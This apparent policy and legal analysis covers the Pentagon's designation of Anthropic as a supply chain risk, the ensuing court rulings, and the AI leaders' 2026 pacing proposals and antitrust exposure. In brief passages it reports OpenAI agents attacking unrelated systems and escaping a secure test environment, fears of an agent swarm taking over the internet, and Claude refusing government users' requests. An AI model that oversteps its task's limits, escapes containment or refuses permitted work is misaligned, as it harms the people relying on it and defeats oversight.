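Altman had backed Anthropic in public, and many OpenAI employees had signed the open letter on Anthropic's red lines. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief for Anthropic in a Washington court on March 13, four days after the company sued, and another in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working in AI argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage the experts best placed to understand the technology from debating its dangers.

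Hundreds of Google employees also wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai, urging him not to deepen the company's military AI work, according to Daily AI Bites, a small site that cites the BBC. They sent the letter days before the Pentagon announced the May agreements, which included Google.

The Clearinghouse docket for the Washington case lists no briefs from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Anthropic's supporters there include 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil-liberties groups of the left and the right, Catholic theologians and former defence secretary Leon Panetta. The closest thing to a corporate protest came from four technology trade associations. In San Francisco, trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A trade association lets a firm object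 to the government's treatment of suppliers without putting its own name on the complaint.

Anthropic received real help, but those who gave it sacrificed little. Employees of rival companies supported it by name, and Altman made some supportive statements. Meanwhile, all three rivals signed agreements to supply the classified networks from which the Pentagon was removing Claude.

### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

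Michael's memorandum describes a risk that grew during the negotiations. Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and, he wrote, on an approval role in operations. In his account, it then used the talks for its own public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, during active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that he said their existing contract plainly allowed. Michael warned that such a company might disable the model or change its behaviour during combat, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that could hide biases or backdoors.

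The complaint about active operations rests on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted Claude could do the job or thought it shouldn't. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Even a department with no interest in these uses can reasonably refuse to promise a vendor that it will avoid them, because the two might later disagree, at a critical moment, about what the promise covers.

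The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued mainly about trust when the appeals court heard the case in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court, made a similar point about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on, because commanders then can't be sure what it will do.

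These are good reasons to prefer another supplier, but they don't explain why the Treasury had to give up Claude too. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that a government that doesn't trust a model can simply decide not to buy it. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

### The ruling in San Francisco

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged its use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to the Pentagon's use of the older law, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems, and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. She suspended the Pentagon's action under that law and the online orders on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27.

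Lin found that the technical case against Anthropic had failed. On March 17, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic then explained that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael wrote only about the risk in future updates. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

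The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, such as planting malicious code, but not a contract term that a company openly insists on. On her reading, such insistence is only a reason to buy from another supplier.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but his letters to the committees discussed none. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

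Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin didn't believe this. Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and the talk of supply chain risk began only after the argument became public. Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited the company's statements to the press. Lin also noted how fast events moved, with the evidence coming one business day after the announcement. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see.

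The government's later conduct weakened its case further. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A government that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to do this. Lin also concluded that the fear was not sincere, based on Michael's "very close" email and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act.

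The government's lawyers wrote that the Pentagon worried about tampering regardless of the rights its contract gave it. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed on February 27. If she is right, the penalty gave Anthropic little reason to sign, although the company couldn't have known that at the time. The lawyers' argument may matter to any firm thinking about giving in.

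Lin rejected part of Anthropic's case, the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic.

### The ruling in Washington

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic's challenge to its use went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8, the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The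 United States had been fighting Iran since the end of February.

At the May 19 hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even setting aside the angry rhetoric and the idea that Anthropic could switch Claude off, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

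*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the reasoning of Judges Katsas and Rao, who formed the majority on September 25. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. The majority found this ample evidence of a risk covered by the law, and held that weighing it against other risks was up to the president and the defence secretary.

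The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse, she disagreed with her colleagues over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk. She had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

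The two courts applied different laws, but they also viewed refusals by Claude differently. Lin described a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. Lin saw such an episode as unrelated to sabotage. The Washington majority cared about whether the tool might refuse, whatever the reason.

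The majority has good reason to worry about software refusing an order in combat, which could endanger soldiers even if the refusal was well meant. But this concern can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic, since every large language model is somewhat unpredictable and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing the contract term. If refusing a term is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the law gives the Pentagon strong leverage in any negotiation.

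Critics of the ruling have focused on this. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), from one of the trade associations that had backed Anthropic, calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors.

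### What remains in force

The exclusion under the 2018 law still stands. Military contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the department can keep removing it from its own systems. Lin's judgment covers the wider measures, so agencies outside the Pentagon may buy from Anthropic again, and a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force may use Claude in its civilian business. The remaining penalty is much smaller than the one Hegseth announced on February 27, but still larger than the loss of a contract.

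On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nothing suggests hostility or bad motives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also argues that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

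The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that he expected the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again, and by then the department will have had many months to build its systems around models from companies that accepted its terms.

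## Can firms agree to slow down without legal protection?

The Pentagon could get around Anthropic's red lines by changing suppliers, but that would not get it around a limit on the pace of AI development. On pace, the state matters mainly as lawmaker, because antitrust law limits what competitors may promise each other. On September 12, 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies publicly backed slower development, and six days later all four companies were defendants in an antitrust suit.

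### What the heads of the companies endorsed

Staff had raised the subject first, in a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its site lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than some news reports gave. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

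Amodei asked for more in his September essay. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, as AI took over more of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

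Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, embedded evaluators. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead.

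The other three leaders replied within nine hours, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes their replies. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed working through. Of the three, only Altman made a commitment. He promised to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had. All four leaders supported a slower pace, but none promised to slow down by any particular amount.

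### What had changed by December

| | Position in September | Own commitment | Steps by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing | Embedded evaluators, whatever others did | Evaluators at work, figures on its pace published, general release of new advanced models paused |
| OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace | Embedded evaluators | Training paused after a security incident, limits based on a common measure proposed |
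| Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | None in Hassabis's reply | Safety talks with Anthropic and OpenAI, by OpenAI's account |
| SpaceXAI | Said Amodei was right | None in Musk's reply | None widely reported |

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, according to Amodei. Outsiders also gained a partial view of its research from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up that research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible reason. But in the pacing model, cooperation depends on how quickly firms can see each other's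 progress, and a rival wondering whether Anthropic is really holding back has to take METR's conclusions on trust.

Anthropic published some figures of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development, so they are best read as a baseline from before any common slowdown.

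Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI was responding to its own accident and could end the pause whenever it was satisfied, whatever its rivals were doing.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal closest to a common speed limit. He published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a stronger model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal that each company individually adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the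 idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its models in that stage. A cap on the computing power used in training could also miss many models if it were set at 10²⁶ operations or higher. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer operations than that to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

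Meanwhile, AI kept improving. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 凤凰网 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion about public models on November 20. Some of these models were probably in training before September, so they can't show whether anyone slowed down afterwards. Anthropic's pause on releases may cost it revenue without slowing its research much if its own engineers can use the withheld models to build the next ones.

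### When firms have agreed to something

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it. Several companies may also slow down at the same time if each decides independently that doing so is in its interest. Two firms playing grim trigger can therefore hold back for years without breaking the law, because each does so only out of fear of what the other would do. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging only parallel conduct fails at the first stage of a case. Plaintiffs must also allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

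Firms can form an agreement, though, without signing anything or even talking privately. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients. He asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas, and they largely did. Nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other, but the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy because each had joined the plan knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

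A firm can get into antitrust trouble for inviting a rival to cooperate, even if the rival never responds. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a call with investors, Valassis had said that it would stop competing with its only major rival for customers, and that it would return to its earlier pricing if the rival didn't do the same. Valassis was openly announcing what game theorists call a trigger strategy, so that its rival would hear it.

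The law therefore tolerates silent cooperation and makes talking legally risky. But firms that don't talk have to guess what their rivals will do, and a firm that isn't confident its rivals will cooperate has good reason to defect first. Talking is the easiest way to build that confidence. It is also how firms would agree on what a limit means, which matters more for pace than for prices because the rate of AI progress has no posted figure like a price.

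### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in San Francisco's federal district court on September 18. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times their proven loss) (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

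The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

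The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver against him. They argue that asking for permission shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that carrying on without it shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a cautious company would be better off not asking. However, Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the defendants asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, which courts have long protected as a right.

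*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, since Amodei named the kind of company he was inviting and a common slowdown needs several of them to join. But the distributors in that case adopted the restrictions, whereas the AI companies' leaders praised an essay. Two of them also agreed to admit inspectors, their only specific commitment, but that doesn't limit how fast any company may go. Lehane's statement is more dangerous for the defendants because it concerns weeks of private work. Much depends on whether the companies discussed how to test models safely or when to release them.

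The plaintiffs also have to show that they have lost something or are about to. If the companies kept improving their models as fast as before, subscribers got what they paid for. The companies' best defense may therefore be that they never slowed down, but that would mean admitting they hadn't kept their public promise to do so.

Suppose that 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a jury found that slower progress had made a year's subscription worth 5% less. Each would have lost $12, for total damages of $120 million, or $360 million after trebling. That is about 2% of the revenue Anthropic expected for 2026, so damages on this scale wouldn't force a company of its size to abandon a limit it valued, though an injunction against the agreement would. The suit could also divide the companies, because each defendant in an antitrust conspiracy can be liable for the entire sum, and if one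 settles, the others remain responsible for the rest. Each therefore has some reason to settle first, much as leniency encourages cartel members to confess first.

No ruling in the case appears to have come by early December, and it is probably still at an early stage.

### Joint refusals and safety standards

If plaintiffs prove certain kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, the court condemns them without examining their effects. It judges most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

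Safety counts for less in that weighing than one might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. A respondent in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned that the case arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

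Another precedent resembles a joint red line. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. The city, their only buyer for this work, soon gave in. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the lawyers had fixed prices illegally, although they had a political message and many people thought the old fees were too low. AI firms refusing to build autonomous weapons would have a better case, since they would not be asking for more money. But they would still be competitors jointly withholding a service from a government, and few lawyers would promise them that a court would treat them differently.

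Courts are more accepting of safety standards, provided that the process for setting them is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled against them, but recognised that private standards can benefit consumers when they are based on expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested parties from biasing the result.

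| What AI firms might do together | Closest comparison | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about threats | Ordinary safety cooperation | Low |
| Write a common testing standard | Fire-safety code | Low to moderate, depending on the procedure |
| Refuse one military use | The Washington lawyers | High, though the motive differs |
| Cap how fast models improve | The engineers' ban on bidding | High |

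The ranking is an estimate, since no court has ruled on any of these for AI. It suggests that the law allows firms to cooperate a good deal on safety but most restricts the kinds of cooperation that would slow them down.

### Washington's response

President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. His administration's main concern has been that the United States might lose its lead over China, and even Amodei's plan accepts that this lead limits how far American companies can slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in their own favour. In his view, firms can slow down without a waiver. That is true of a company acting alone, but it would lose ground to every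 rival that didn't follow.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

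The request for legal protection seems to have grown since September. Amodei's essay proposed a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which governments would only have to permit (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Congress had been considering an even narrower measure, a July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to protect AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill, before further negotiations (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Protection for sharing threat information would not cover an agreement on the pace of development, which carries the greatest legal risk.

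But the government was willing to sponsor a joint commitment itself. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and that officials were considering whether to give the accord legal force. It created no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The firms could thus make joint promises about how carefully they worked, with the president's approval, as long as those promises didn't slow them down.

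### Who would benefit from an exemption?

An exemption would remove Sherman Act liability for the conduct it covered, including liability to private plaintiffs. Congress has exempted other groups before, such as farmers' cooperatives and insurers. Critics object that this exemption would protect the companies already leading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a "ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks.

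The objection that an exemption would help incumbents is strong if everyone has to obey the limit. A leader that persuades its rivals to stop improving keeps its lead, and a rich company can meet a costly safety standard more easily than a start-up can. The objection is weaker if only the leaders slow down, because companies outside the agreement could then catch up, just as firms outside a cartel profit from the high price without restricting their own output. An exemption for voluntary pacing would help incumbents mostly if they also used their protected meetings to divide customers, shut out newcomers or lobby for rules that only they could meet. That is a real danger, since a government that has agreed not to prosecute has less reason to scrutinize the meetings.

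Most experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. One respondent asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. A third preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to amend or withdraw when it is no longer useful. Another thought a standard-setting body could work within existing law, and one wanted the government to simply regulate AI in advance.

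A business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do. It binds no one else, so subscribers could sue the next day, a weakness that *Buist* makes obvious. The letter would also be less useful to firms that doubted the next administration would agree. An American exemption would similarly leave firms exposed abroad. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes, and its later guidance for standards among competitors offers a soft safe harbour only for sustainability.

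Talks under government supervision would answer some objections from both sides. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, already allows such talks. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. Officials take part in the meetings, and the attorney general and the FTC's chair monitor the results. Medical suppliers used this procedure to coordinate during the pandemic in 2020. But Congress wrote the act to help the country get more of what its defence needs, and using it to slow an industry down would strain that purpose. The president would also have to want the talks to happen.

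### When the state stops a release itself

The government can hold back a model without an agreement among firms. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what technology may go to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

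This power reaches further than the supply chain risk designation, which now covers Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and contracts. A firm can choose to give up the Pentagon as a customer, but it can't do business without products it is allowed to sell. Governments have sound reasons to control the export of dangerous technology, and the June action can't have been a response to Amodei's essay, which came three months later. Still, any company considering joining a slowdown the president opposes now knows that officials can take its best models off the market within weeks of launch.

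The same power could also make a slowdown lawful. A firm that holds back a model on the government's orders has not made an agreement with its competitors, and the *Buist* plaintiffs themselves stress that no agency had compelled the defendants' conduct. In June, however, the Commerce Department made only Anthropic withdraw its models. Unlike a limit that binds every firm, this left rivals free to pick up the sales Anthropic lost for 19 days. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits for every leading developer. Such a law would need no antitrust waiver, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

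## Did the firms behave as the models predict?

Most of the models predict when a firm will drop a limit it shares with other firms. It is doubtful that the AI companies shared such a limit in February 2026, and this affects which predictions their conduct can test.

### Was there an agreement to break?

Several firms held similar red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's red lines as "generally shared" by other leading labs. Google said it also opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). But similar limits do not amount to a pact, and no firm is known to have promised to turn the Pentagon down if it punished a rival for refusing.

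Employees clearly didn't think such a promise existed. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. They were describing the problem of confidence from the two-firm game.

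Altman came closest to a common stand. On the evening of February 26, he told his staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry", as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports. But he also wrote that he still wanted a deal for classified work, and he announced one the next day.

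By then the firms' practices had also diverged. According to The Decoder (2026), a senior official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop the guardrails that apply to ordinary users in their Pentagon work. So the firms were never all restraining themselves and each receiving the payoff R. Because there was no agreement, the dispute can't test the threshold for δ, but it can test the theory of how coalitions form and how a buyer prevents them. Amodei's call for a slowdown that September came closer to an agreement, because he publicly proposed a common limit and rivals replied.

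### Five predictions

| Prediction | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that values restraint least signs first | Borne out for the first signer, doubtful for the next two | The Pentagon's offers to each firm, with dates |
| Later signers get worse terms | Untestable so far | Prices and full contracts |
| Rivals don't punish a firm that signs | Borne out | Proof that a firm privately withheld business or safety findings |
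| Support for the holdout takes cheap forms | Mostly borne out | A rival that gave up work for Anthropic's sake |
| One willing supplier is enough | Contradicted in the short run | A single model that quickly replaced Claude across the Pentagon |

In theory, a buyer making divide-and-conquer offers starts with the firm that cares least about the limit. xAI signed first. Its deal became public on February 23, and it accepted all lawful uses without any reported exception. OpenAI and Google both spoke up for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while xAI made no widely reported statement of that kind. This is some evidence, apart from the early signing, that xAI cared less. Without such evidence the reasoning would be circular, because the prediction can't fail if signing early is the only sign of caring little.

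The order of signing after xAI fits the models less well. OpenAI signed on February 27 and Google two months later, although Google seems to have insisted on less. Google's legal review may simply have taken longer. The Pentagon also didn't approach the firms one at a time, since it was pressing all four for the same clause by mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

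The theory also predicts that a buyer gives the first firm to sign a large reward and the rest very little. OpenAI doesn't fit this prediction, because it signed after xAI but seems to have obtained more protection. Google signed after OpenAI and seems to have obtained less protection than OpenAI did, as the theory predicts. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety software, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

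That evidence is thin. Google has never confirmed its terms, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out that the report that it accepted "any lawful government purpose" rests on one anonymous source. OpenAI has published only part of its contract. One supplier in the May group said its agreement required human oversight in some situations, so not all later signers got bad terms. The theory is also mainly about money, and the Pentagon didn't disclose what it paid each company. Some of the May signers didn't have formal contracts yet, according to the Miami Herald.

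Ordinary bargaining power could also explain Google's terms. In February the Pentagon badly needed a second supplier, but by late April it had two. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, a kind of rule that makes divide-and-conquer offers harder. If the reports of Google's terms are accurate, either the Pentagon didn't extend OpenAI's terms to Google or Google didn't insist on them.

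The prediction about punishment was largely accurate. Anthropic's only visible response to OpenAI's deal was criticism, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's leaked memo drew a backlash from people who had been sympathetic to his company. Anthropic then did business with SpaceX, the owner of xAI, which had been the first firm to sign. In May, about ten weeks after xAI's Pentagon deal, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic was desperately short of computing power and SpaceX had more than it could use.

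The deal even gave Musk's firm, which had signed, some power over Anthropic, which had refused. Musk reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) called this condition "a new form of supply chain risk". However, the lack of punishment only weakly supports the theory, because without an agreement Anthropic had no breach to punish.

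Anthropic's conduct is harder to reconcile with grim trigger, because it didn't drop its limits when a rival did. It publicly refused the clause three days after xAI's deal became known, and kept both red lines in talks after OpenAI signed. In the two-firm table, it chose S − h over P + m. Either it is close to the committed type in the reputation models, or it expected refusal to help it with customers and staff.

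Support for Anthropic mostly required little sacrifice, as predicted. Employees of rival firms signed a court brief in a personal capacity. In their own brief, the trade associations cited the "immediate and concrete consequences" for their members (CCIA, 2026). While negotiating his own contract, Altman urged the Pentagon not to impose the designation. The clearest exception is Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI and resigned over its deal, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

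In Cason and Mui's experiment, the messages that helped most came from the follower who stood to profit, and Altman's memo resembles those messages. But Altman had promised only to seek the same limits, and he could believe he had obtained them.

Contrary to the prediction, one willing supplier was not enough, at least for the first few months. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that even with xAI signed up, officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult and hurried to restart talks with OpenAI. Grok, xAI's model, was not a complete substitute, and the Pentagon was still using Claude in late April. Tom's Hardware reports that Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, also considered it important not to rely on one supplier. If OpenAI and Google had both refused in February, they might have delayed the Pentagon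 considerably, even with xAI on its side.

The Pentagon, however, may not need any of these firms to cross one of the two red lines, the one on fully autonomous weapons. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run inside a drone. Smaller programs already do that work. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones that use machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips. A joint refusal by the four labs would have had little effect on such weapons.

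### Earlier retreats from military limits

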